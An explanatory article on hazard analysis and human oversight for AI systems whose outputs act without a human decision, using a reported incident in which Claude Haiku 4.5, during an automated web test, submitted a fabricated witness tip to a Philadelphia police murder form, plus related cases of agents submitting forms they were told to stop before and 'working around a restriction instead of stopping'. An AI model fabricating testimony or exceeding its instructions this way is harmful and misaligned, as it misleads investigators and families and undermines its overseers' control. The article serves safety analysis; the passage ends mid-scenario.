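# Hazard analysis and safety cases for AI systems that act without a human decision

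## What does it mean for an AI output to act without a human decision?

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, ideally before it has caused any. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in the chemical industry, nuclear power and aviation developed both during the twentieth century, largely because they had few chances to learn by trial and error with a reactor or an airliner.

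A person still reviews most AI output, such as a draft or a suggestion, before using or discarding it. But companies and public bodies also connect models directly to valves, vehicles, claims systems and official records, where an output takes effect before any person has decided that it should. Automatic control without a human decision is much older than AI (a thermostat does it), and it is often the right design. An airbag, for example, would be useless if it needed a person's approval to inflate. With an AI controller, however, the possible mistakes are hard to list in advance.

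### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's *System Card* (2025) describes it as small, fast, and good at coding and operating a computer. Anthropic disclosed the episode on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The fullest news account is an ABC News story carried by the radio station 102.5 The Bone, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

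Nobody had asked the model for a tip. It was running an automated test that involved, in Anthropic's words, "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." The instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or submitting "anything destructive," but they "did not rule out form submissions," according to the company, as quoted by 102.5 The Bone.

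One of the random pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the police department launched to gather tips on open homicide cases, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The model filled in and submitted a form on the page, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street whose name it had taken from the page. Anthropic said the site gave no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip also asked the police to get in touch, but the model had left the name and contact fields empty.

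The tip went into the department's records, but the email announcing it went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts from the police statements that, because the email went to spam, the tip never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, where staff would have vetted it, and no one at the department read it.

Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered lower-risk for last. It reached this one on September 28, 72 days after the submission, and shut the test down the same day. The police heard about it nine days later, on October 7 (Bot Mutiny points out that Anthropic's report gives October 8). Officers searched the site's records and found the tip only after that, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's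 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay "unacceptable."

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of this and the similar cases it disclosed as "minimal", and nothing in the news accounts contradicts that. The reason is less clear. The police credited their human-review safeguards, but that is hard to reconcile with the sequence of events, since the spam filter acted first and no reviewer ever saw the tip. Review might well have caught it, but this episode doesn't show whether it would have. The filter kept the tip from detectives, but also from anyone who might have noticed that something odd was arriving through the form.

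### The four links

The Philadelphia case has four links: the output, the interface through which it acts, the process it changes, and the way anyone finds out what happened. Any later analysis of an AI system needs to cover all four.

The output was a few sentences of text and a command to submit them. In a chat window, the same sentences would have been harmless fiction. The interface, a web form, made them testimony. Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be producing example content "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal," and that may be right. Novaknown responds that a tip box cannot distinguish example content from testimony. That response is enough for tracing harm, because the submission did not include the model's reasons for writing the text. Those reasons start to matter when someone has to choose a fix.

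An AI system can also misjudge what an interface will do. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Several times it submitted the form anyway, "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page." Many websites have such a page, but on one that doesn't, the click submits the form. Novaknown also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, and that the department processed none of them.

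The process is whatever happens beyond the interface, in this case the handling of homicide tips: storing, notifying, vetting and investigating. The last link is how people find out what happened, and it is easy to leave off the diagram because it does nothing at the moment of the event. In Philadelphia, a different organisation read the transcripts afterwards, and the police complained about how slow this was.

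A physical system can work the same way. For example, a hypothetical water-treatment plant supplies about 100,000 people with 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour. An AI system reads the flow, the cloudiness of the river water and the chlorine level, and sets a new chlorine dose every minute. The treated water spends half an hour in a contact tank, where the chlorine kills microbes, before it enters the mains.

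| Link | Police tip | Water plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | An invented sighting and a submit command | A new chlorine dose |
| Interface | A public web form | The control line to the dosing pump |
| Process | The handling of homicide tips | The disinfection of a town's water |
| How anyone finds out | A review of test transcripts, 72 days later | A chlorine sensor after the tank or, if that fails, laboratory samples or sick customers |

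### The human decision point

A human decision point is a step at which a person has the information, time, authority and practical ability to stop an output before it takes effect. Information means the person can see enough of the output and its setting to judge it. Time means they can finish judging it before the effect begins. Authority means their job allows them to refuse the output. Practical ability means the refusal works, for example because a switch cuts the pump or a queue holds the letter until someone releases it. A step that lacks any of the four is not a decision point, even if the procedure manual calls it one.

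The definition applies to one effect at a time. The first effect of the Philadelphia tip was a new entry in police records. Anthropic's staff had authority over the test and could stop it, as they did in September, but in July they lacked the information. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone was watching the run. The police had no step between the form and the records, so this effect had no human decision point. The next effect would have been detectives spending time on the tip. Vetting came before that and could have been a human decision point, but this would have depended mostly on the information the vetter had. The tip named a real street, and little about it would have looked strange to a vetter apart from the empty contact fields.

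At the water plant, an operator on the night shift has authority over the pump and can switch it to manual. The system sets 1,440 doses a day, though, and no operator can judge each of them in the minute available. The individual dose therefore acts without a human decision, by design. The operator may still be a decision point for something slower, such as whether to keep the AI system in charge at all during a flood. (Whether a reviewer who seems to meet all four conditions really decides anything is a harder question.)

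### Physical and institutional processes

Chlorine dosing is a physical process, while tip handling is an institutional one. The harms they can cause tend to differ in speed, scale, reversibility and visibility. These differences affect which protections can work.

The speed of a physical process limits how quickly an AI system's error can cause harm. If the plant's AI system wrongly cuts the disinfectant dose at 3:00, poorly disinfected water enters the mains at about 3:30, and another 1,000 cubic metres follow every hour. That leaves about half an hour to intervene. The harm is also limited to people who drink the plant's water. Illness cannot be undone, but it is noticeable, and a sensor will usually detect the problem earlier.

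As an example of an institutional process, imagine a licensing office whose AI system reads medical letters and invalidates the licences of unfit drivers. The system confuses two people with the same name and invalidates the wrong licence in a fraction of a second, with no visible sign. Five weeks later, a police officer stops a delivery driver, who learns that her licence and probably her insurance are void. The office can restore her record in minutes, but it can't as easily restore the job she lost in the meantime. Equipment doesn't limit how many people the system can harm, because it can process every driver's file in one night. Benefit and fraud-detection systems have caused this kind of harm on a national scale.

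These tendencies have exceptions. Lead from old pipes can poison a town for years without anyone noticing, and in August 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, which is faster than most chemical accidents. Asking the four questions about each process is safer than inferring the answers from its type.

### Losses, hazards and safeguards

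A loss is an outcome that those affected will not accept, such as death, injury, or income wrongly taken away. Analysts list the losses first, and the list depends partly on values. At the plant, it would include people falling ill and people going without water. For the police tip, it might include wasted detective time, false hope for a grieving family, and suspicion falling on an innocent person. None of these happened. Anthropic and the department seem to have disagreed partly because they had different losses in mind. Anthropic called the consequences "minimal", while the department was angry that fabricated evidence had reached a homicide case at all.

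A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Water leaving the plant with too little chlorine is a hazard. Perhaps nobody falls ill if the river is clean that day, but many people will after a sewage spill upstream. In Philadelphia, the hazard was a false statement in the records of a murder case, entered as if a witness had made it. It lasted 81 days before the police knew of it, and the conditions that would have led to a loss never arose. Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because they can control the chlorine but not the spill.

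Risk combines the likelihood of a loss with its severity, usually by multiplying the two. Suppose a dosing failure makes 200 townspeople ill once every 50 years on average. That is four illnesses a year, the same as from a minor defect that makes one person ill every three months. Many people would regard the rare mass poisoning as worse, but multiplying likelihood by severity gives both failures the same risk.

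A safeguard, which engineers also call a barrier or protection layer, is anything that stops a hazard from arising or from becoming a loss. After the Philadelphia case, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. This stops the hazard from arising, since a model with no connection cannot file a tip. Police vetting stops the hazard from becoming a loss by keeping detectives from acting on a false tip that already exists. The spam filter had the same effect in July, but it is doubtful that anyone could count on it next time, because the police have not explained why it caught this message.

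Many safeguards work by moving the process into a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is absent. At the plant, that means closing the outlet valve. This state is safe only for a limited time, because the town then relies on stored water and after some hours is close to running out, which is the second loss on the list. An aircraft at cruising altitude has no safe state within reach. For a doubtful tip, "unverified, take no action" is a workable safe state. Finding one for a welfare payment is much harder, because withholding the money can itself be the loss.

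### When nothing is broken

Classical reliability engineering deals largely with components that break. If the plant's chlorine sensor sticks at its last reading, for example, it no longer works as designed. A technician can find the fault and fix it by replacing the sensor.

Suppose instead that every sensor and pump works, but ash and organic matter from a wildfire have washed into the river. Organic matter uses up chlorine. The AI system was trained on three years of records with no wildfire in them, so it sets the chlorine dose that used to be right for water this cloudy, which is now too low. This is a performance insufficiency, a wrong output from a component that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Replacing the model with an identical copy would not correct the dose, and a second copy running as a check would most likely make the same error.

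Machine learning is prone to this kind of failure because developers train models on examples instead of writing down the correct response to every situation. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples well, but for situations not in the examples, engineers have no specification against which to call an output a malfunction. The errors cluster in situations that the examples covered badly, whereas failures from worn parts arrive at random over time. Every copy of the model shares the same errors.

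Road-vehicle engineers met this problem early, in driver-assistance systems. An automatic emergency brake may mistake a steel bridge for a stopped car and brake hard on a clear motorway, even though its radar and software have not malfunctioned. The older vehicle standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, so it is of little help in such a case. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk when the system does what its designers built it to do. It covers performance insufficiencies and gaps in the specification. Engineers applying it look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as a bridge just past a crest, that turn a latent weakness into dangerous behaviour.

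The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers should address known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or limiting where it may operate. They should search for unknown hazardous ones through analysis, simulation and driving until they can argue that few enough remain, though no amount of searching can show that none do. Anthropic says its new tooling blocked all the cases in its report when the company tested it on them, but those cases were already known, so the result doesn't show that the tooling would block unknown ones.

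In the Philadelphia case, too, nothing had broken. The form accepted text and the database stored it. The instructions prohibited destructive submissions but did not cover forms in general, and the model did not treat an invented sighting in a murder case as destructive. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping." That fits the tip poorly, because no restriction blocked the submission. The tip is better described as the result of a specification gap and a performance insufficiency. That description suggests different repairs, namely tighter instructions and an operating domain (the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work) much narrower than "randomly selected webpages", which is almost unlimited.

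### The order of work

Safety engineers usually start by agreeing on the losses to prevent, then look for hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Somebody doing this for Anthropic's web test might have asked what happens if the random page belongs to a hospital or a police force. Next, the engineers trace each hazard to its causes, usually several together, such as a stuck sensor, an unfamiliar river or a missing line in the instructions. They add safeguards and estimate how often each will fail when needed. They then set out the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, so that someone with no stake in the project can challenge it.

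Once the system is running, engineers can use incidents and near misses (events that could have caused a loss but did not) to find and correct errors in the analysis, but only if somebody notices these events. Of the 20 visa applications that Novaknown describes, 19 reached the State Department's form in August, while the July tip sat unread in Philadelphia.

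## When does a person in the chain count as a decision point?

Most organisations that automate a decision can name a person who signs, watches or approves at some stage. Whether that person is a human decision point depends on the four conditions: information, time, authority and practical ability. A job description usually shows whether the person has authority. The other three conditions require investigation, which journalists carried out in one well-documented case at an American health insurer.

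### Seconds per file

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people, doctors signed rejections without opening the patients' files, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023. An algorithm compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. Claims that didn't match went to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who rejected them in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to reject 50 claims.

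Internal documents show that doctors issued more than 300,000 such denials over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. At five minutes a claim, that would have taken about five years of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system, PXDX, to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also said the reviews never deny anyone care because they come after treatment. That timing affects the list of losses, since an unexpected bill is usually less serious than an untreated illness, but it doesn't make the doctor's signature a decision point. If the documents and former employees are right,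 the doctors had the authority to pay a claim, and probably the practical ability, but lacked both the information and the time to tell which claims deserved payment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny, but he also said PXDX cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

PXDX is a lookup list and much simpler than a trained model, but a signature on a model's output can be just as empty.

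Patients could appeal, but only after the denial had taken effect. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. If wrongly refused patients appeal at that rate, 950 of every 1,000 wrong denials stand even if every appeal succeeds. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was among the few who persisted. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

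The chair of a congressional committee that opened an inquiry into PXDX pointed to Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a different part of its business. ProPublica reported that members of those plans appeal about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals are overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 80% isn't the error rate for all those refusals, or for PXDX. It does suggest that reviewing a refusal again often changes the decision.

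### When the advice is wrong

Even if Cigna's doctors had ten minutes and the whole file, they would still know the algorithm's conclusion before they started reading. That could expose them to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, even against contrary evidence. Aviation researchers described it first, and much of the recent experimental work is in radiology, where an experimenter can plant wrong advice and count how many people reading the images accept it.

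Dratsch and colleagues did this in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a newly developed AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

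| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review, the comparison is sound, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to hospitals, partly because no real product was involved. The percentages also compare wrong advice with right advice, so some of the gap may be due to right advice helping. In addition, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which is probably a far higher error rate than that of any product a hospital would keep. It's hard to say which way that biases the result. Readers would have better reason to trust a more accurate system, but they would also get less practice at catching its mistakes.

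In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in brain scans from 20 cases, once with AI markings and once without. In some cases the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

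Oversight by the most experienced readers worked in this experiment and largely failed in the mammography one. Nine readers at three levels of experience are too few to support a firm conclusion. The tasks may also explain part of the difference. When the AI marks an artery, an expert can examine that exact spot and dismiss the mark if it is wrong. The expert has no such spot to check when the AI gives a wrong overall grade or misses an aneurysm.

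Warning people about a system's errors does not reliably stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians reading chest X-rays who followed wrong advice even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable. The same review describes a pathology assistant that improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. A hospital interested in average accuracy would want that assistant, but a safety analyst could not safely count on the pathologist to catch its mistakes.

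*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, describes the opposite error, "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject information because an algorithm supplied it. An operator at the water plant with this habit would keep overriding good doses.

### A clerk and a score

A clerk who must follow a score lacks authority, however much time and information the clerk has. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to determine who makes the decision in such a case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that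 its customers made the decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. If SCHUFA was right about who decides, this protection had a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ, because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it, because lenders generally don't know how the score is calculated.

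The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) closed the loophole by treating the calculation of the score as an automated decision in its own right, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU's conclusion depends on a finding of fact. The German court that referred the case had found that too low a score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

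A safety analyst would take a similar view, looking at what happens at the bank's desk rather than who signs the letter. The lender's clerk may also lack the information needed to count as a decision point. Even a clerk who is free to depart from the score has little basis for doing so if they cannot see what went into it.

Later cases have mostly concerned explanations. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts a CJEU ruling from February 2025. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases brought against SCHUFA. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA formally won all four appeals and that the cases go back to a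 court in Dresden. The Federal Court's reasoning nevertheless helps claimants. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, explains that claimants need to show only that SCHUFA sent a company their score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA rebuts this.

One objection was that banking law already obliges banks to assess creditworthiness for themselves. The court replied that such a duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice. The same is true of any instruction in an operating manual that staff should use their own judgement.

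The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company could then automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital-rights network EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), found that an early compromise text among the member states had dropped this change. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their position in October 2026, but negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own. Until a new text passes, the SCHUFA reading of Article 22 still applies.

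### Told afterwards, or asked too often

An operator who learns of an output after it has taken effect is too late to prevent that effect. They may still be a decision point for a later effect, as police vetting might have been in Philadelphia.

Often the easiest fix is to delay the effect of the system's decision so that a person can still stop it. Suppose a licensing office's AI system invalidates licences at midnight and a clerk gets the list at nine. By then, the clerk can only reinstate people who are already driving without a valid licence. If the office holds the invalidations until five in the afternoon, the clerk might notice that the system has confused two people who share a name, provided the list is short enough to read and includes more than names. The drawback is that unfit drivers keep their licences for another 17 hours. Delay is harder at a water plant, where water keeps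 flowing while a person reviews the decision.

A user who must approve each step of an AI agent has the opposite problem. Many agents ask before they send a message, delete a file or run a command, which nominally meets all four conditions. But suppose a programmer's agent asks 150 times a working day and proposes something harmful once a month. The programmer would have to read about 3,000 requests to catch each harmful one, and would probably stop reading them long before it came. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites this problem, called approval fatigue, as a reason not to depend on confirmations, but does not measure it.

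They also give an example in which the user pays attention and still can't prevent the harm. A calendar agent notices that a medical appointment clashes with a work meeting and asks whether to move the meeting. The user agrees. The agent then emails the colleagues about the change, in wording the user hasn't approved, and reveals that the appointment is for a sexually transmitted disease.

Doshi and colleagues propose sorting actions in advance. Software outside the agent would block unacceptable actions, allow safe ones, and ask the user only when a real loss is possible. They tested this with a formal model of the calendar agent, in which a checking program found no remaining way for private data to leak. The test involved no users, so it remains a reasonable guess that people would read ten questions a week more carefully than 150 a day.

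The programmer example also shows that the four conditions establish only whether a person could stop an output, not how often that person will.

### When process-safety analysts count an operator

Chemical plants have relied on operators as safeguards for decades, and their analysts have had to put a number on that second question. In a layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies together the failure probabilities of successive safeguards, an analyst may "credit" an operator's response only if it meets a fairly strict set of conditions:

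- An alarm alerts the operator, using a sensor and wiring that the original fault cannot also have disabled.
- The alarm calls for a specific action that the plant has written down beforehand, not for open-ended diagnosis.
- Someone is always present to hear it, and has enough time to notice, check and act before the harm occurs. A common minimum is ten minutes for an action in the control room, and more if somebody has to walk to a valve.
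- The operators have trained for the response and practise it, and technicians regularly test the alarm and the equipment it depends on.

If all these conditions hold, analysts usually assume a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, meaning that the operator fails to prevent the harm one time in ten. This figure is a convention, not a measurement of any particular operator. If a condition is missing, analysts usually assume a probability of 1, which gives the operator no credit for preventing the harm.

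The radiologists in the mammography experiment gave a wrong rating in 55% to 80% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The comparison with 0.1 is rough, since reading a mammogram is harder than answering an alarm and the same radiologists got nearly a fifth of the images wrong even with good advice. Another difference is that the alarm comes from a separate instrument and alerts the operator to a problem. Even a skilled person reviewing AI output normally has no such signal, only the output, which looks much the same whether it is right or wrong.

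If the water plant's dose is wrongly cut at 3:00, the sensor after the contact tank detects the weak water only at 3:30, as it enters the mains. An operator who relies on that sensor can limit how much weak water gets through but can't stop the first of it, so an analyst can't credit the operator with preventing the hazard. A second sensor at the tank's inlet, separate from the one the AI system reads, would raise an alarm at about 3:02. If the operator needs three minutes to notice the alarm, ten to check the reading and five to close the outlet valve, the valve is shut by 3:20, before the weak water reaches the mains. With training and regular tests, an analyst could reasonably assume a 0.1 probability that the operator fails to close the valve in time.

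That figure applies to the wrongly cut dose but not to the wildfire. After a fire, organic matter keeps using up chlorine for the whole half-hour the water is in the tank, so the water may pass the inlet sensor with a nearly normal reading and leave with far too little chlorine. A sensor halfway along would show more of the decline, but it would leave only 15 minutes for a response that takes 18. The same operator therefore earns credit as a safeguard against the wrongly cut dose but not against the wildfire.

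| Person | What is missing | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cigna doctor signing a batch | Information and time | None |
| Clerk who gets the licence list the next morning | Time | None for the invalidation itself |
| Bank clerk bound by a score | Authority, and usually information | None |
| User who approves every prompt | An independent alarm, and any test of how often they refuse | None |
| Night operator with an inlet alarm | Nothing, if the dose was wrongly cut | 0.1 |

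### Keeping a reviewer without relying on one

The best reason to keep a person in the chain is that people and models tend to make different mistakes. A second copy of the water plant's model would not help after the wildfire, but an operator who had driven to work through smoke might know better. That knowledge could not have come from the training records, and no engineer had to foresee that the plant would need it. Human involvement can also help in institutions. Michigan's unemployment agency had a lower error rate in fraud cases where staff took part, though the rate was still high.

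The experiments suggest that people do worst in the cases where the safeguard is needed, which is a reason not to rely on the reviewer. This is hard to notice from inside the organisation. If a model is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything is also right 99 times in 100, and looks excellent until someone examines a case the model got wrong. The designers may also have left out an automatic shut-off because their diagram included human review, and the reviewer can be blamed after a failure.

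Both arguments seem right, and they are compatible. An organisation can keep its reviewers for the errors nobody foresaw while giving them no credit in the risk calculation until it has measured how often they miss an error. It can measure this by planting errors, as airport security services do with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If a reviewer catches 30 planted errors out of 30, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the reviewer's miss rate is below one in ten, as long as the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Counting how often reviewers overrule the model is not an adequate measure, because a low count could mean an excellent model or an inattentive reviewer.

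## How are hazards found before anything goes wrong?

Hazard analysis is mostly the work of thinking of possible failures before they happen. An analyst can credit the night operator with catching a wrongly cut dose, for example, only because somebody thought of that failure beforehand. People who analyse AI systems usually adapt one of three older methods. HAZOP starts from the flows in a process, FMEA starts from its parts, and STPA starts from its commands. The differences are clearest when a team applies all three to the same system.

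### The plant

The water-treatment plant and its numbers are invented, but the numbers are realistic in size. A pump adds chlorine solution to the river water, normally 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Microbes and organic matter use up about 1 milligram of that during the half-hour the water spends in the contact tank. This leaves the plant's target of 1 milligram per litre at the outlet. If the outlet level falls below 0.5 milligrams per litre, an alarm sounds in the control room.

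The AI system sets the dose every minute without an operator's approval, using sensors for flow, cloudiness and outlet chlorine. The alarm uses the same chlorine sensor.

### HAZOP: guide words for the dose signal

HAZOP stands for hazard and operability study. Qi, Conmy and colleagues trace the method to the chemical industry and a 1974 article by H. Lawley in their paper *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. A team that includes people who run and maintain the plant takes one flow at a time and states its purpose. The team then combines the flow with guide words such as "no", "more" and "late", and looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. The guide words are deliberately generic so that the team discusses more than the problems it already worries about.

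The dose signal is meant to set the pump's dose every minute so that 1 milligram per litre remains at the outlet.

| Guide word | Deviation | A possible cause | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No new dose arrives | The AI system restarts after an update | The pump repeats the last dose while the river changes |
| More | The dose is too high | Algae on the cloudiness sensor make clear water look dirty | The water smells of chlorine and may be unsafe to drink |
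| Less | The water gets less chlorine than the signal calls for | The chlorine solution has lost strength in hot weather | Weakly disinfected water enters the mains |
| Late | The dose suits water that has already passed the pump | A storm changes the river within minutes | Dirty water gets too little chlorine |
| As well as | Two doses reach the pump | An operator types in a dose while the AI system keeps sending its own | The pump follows whichever came last |
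| Other than | The number means something else | After an update, the AI system sends kilograms per hour and the pump reads milligrams per litre | The dose is right at normal flow and wrong at any other |

The error in the last row could go unnoticed through a lot of testing. At 1,000 cubic metres an hour, 2 milligrams per litre equals 2 kilograms an hour, so the two numbers match. If one of the river pumps is out for repair, the flow might drop to 500. The AI system then correctly requests 1 kilogram an hour, but the dosing pump adds 1 milligram per litre instead of 2, and the water uses up all of it. The outlet sensor shows this only after an hour, because slower water takes longer to cross the tank.

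The entries in the "less" row depend on who takes part in the analysis. Someone who handles the chlorine solution knows that it weakens in warm storage, while a group of software engineers given the same guide word might list only errors in the signal.

### FMEA: two rows and a product

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists every component, each way it can fail and what would follow. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A detection score of 10 means nobody would notice the failure in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with high numbers first.

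| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlet chlorine sensor | Sticks at its last reading | The AI system doses for a false chlorine level, and the alarm stays silent | The sensor's self-test | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Dosing model | Sets too low a dose for water unlike its training records | Weakly disinfected water enters the mains | The outlet alarm | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |

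The team could base the sensor's occurrence score on maintenance records, but the model's score is close to a guess. The team might choose 2 because the plant has had no wildfire or similar event in three years. But the model learned from records of those same three years, so it learned nothing about ash, and the team can't use those records to estimate how often ash will come.

Multiplying the scores has well-known problems. The scores are ranks, so an occurrence score of 4 means more often than a 2, but not necessarily twice as often, and on many scales it means far more than twice. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, so different problems often tie. These two tie even though a better self-test would help with the sensor but not the ash.

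A severe failure can also rank below a milder one. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025), a scientist at Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, scores the failures of a driverless factory vehicle as a worked example. An attack on the collision-avoidance sensors, which could make the vehicle miss a real obstacle, has the maximum severity of 10 and a product of 160 (10 × 2 × 8). A route-planning failure that causes detours and erratic movements has a severity of 7 but a product of 168 (7 × 4 × 6). A team that followed this ranking and had time for only one failure would work on route planning. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the product in their joint FMEA handbook with a priority table that puts severity first.

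The rows are useful even without the arithmetic. A full FMEA of the plant would have hundreds of them, including rows for uninteresting parts such as the small valve that stops chlorine solution from draining into the water when the pump is off.

### STPA: four steps and one bad morning

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats accidents as failures of control. The STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with accidents in which no part broke. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down its engines once sensors in its legs registered the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody put this in the software requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

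An STPA of the plant has four steps.

The losses are people falling ill from microbes, being harmed by excess chlorine, and going without water. The matching hazards are water leaving the tank with too little chlorine, water leaving with too much, and stored water running low. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint, such as "water must not leave the tank with less than 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre".

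The team draws the **control structure**, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. The operator gives the AI system a target and can take over from it. The AI system commands the pump and gets feedback from the three sensors. It also has an internal picture of the process, which STPA calls a process model. Here, that is whatever the system learned about rivers from three years of data. Maintenance technicians belong in the drawing too, because they can take a sensor out of service.

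**Unsafe control actions.** For every command, the team considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.

| Kind | Example for the dose command | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The AI system does not raise the dose when the water starts using up more chlorine | Too little chlorine |
| Given when unsafe | It lowers the dose because the river looks clear, although dissolved ash is using up chlorine | Too little chlorine |
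| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It raises the dose for a surge of dirty water after the surge has passed the pump | Too little chlorine, then too much |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | It keeps up a storm dose for hours after the river has cleared | Too much chlorine |

The team then writes **loss scenarios**, which describe how each unsafe command could come about. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) sorts them into four types: the controller behaves wrongly, its feedback is wrong or missing, its command never arrives, or the controlled process misbehaves. The scenario below belongs to the feedback type and explains the "not given" row.

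At 10:00 a technician replaces the membrane of the outlet chlorine sensor. The new membrane gives meaningless readings for two hours while it settles, so the technician presses "hold", and the sensor keeps sending its last good reading, 1.0. The manufacturer added this feature to keep maintenance from setting off alarms. At 10:20 rainwater full of dissolved peat reaches the plant from the moors. The water is brown but not cloudy, so the cloudiness sensor shows nothing unusual, but it uses up 1.7 milligrams of chlorine per litre instead of 1.

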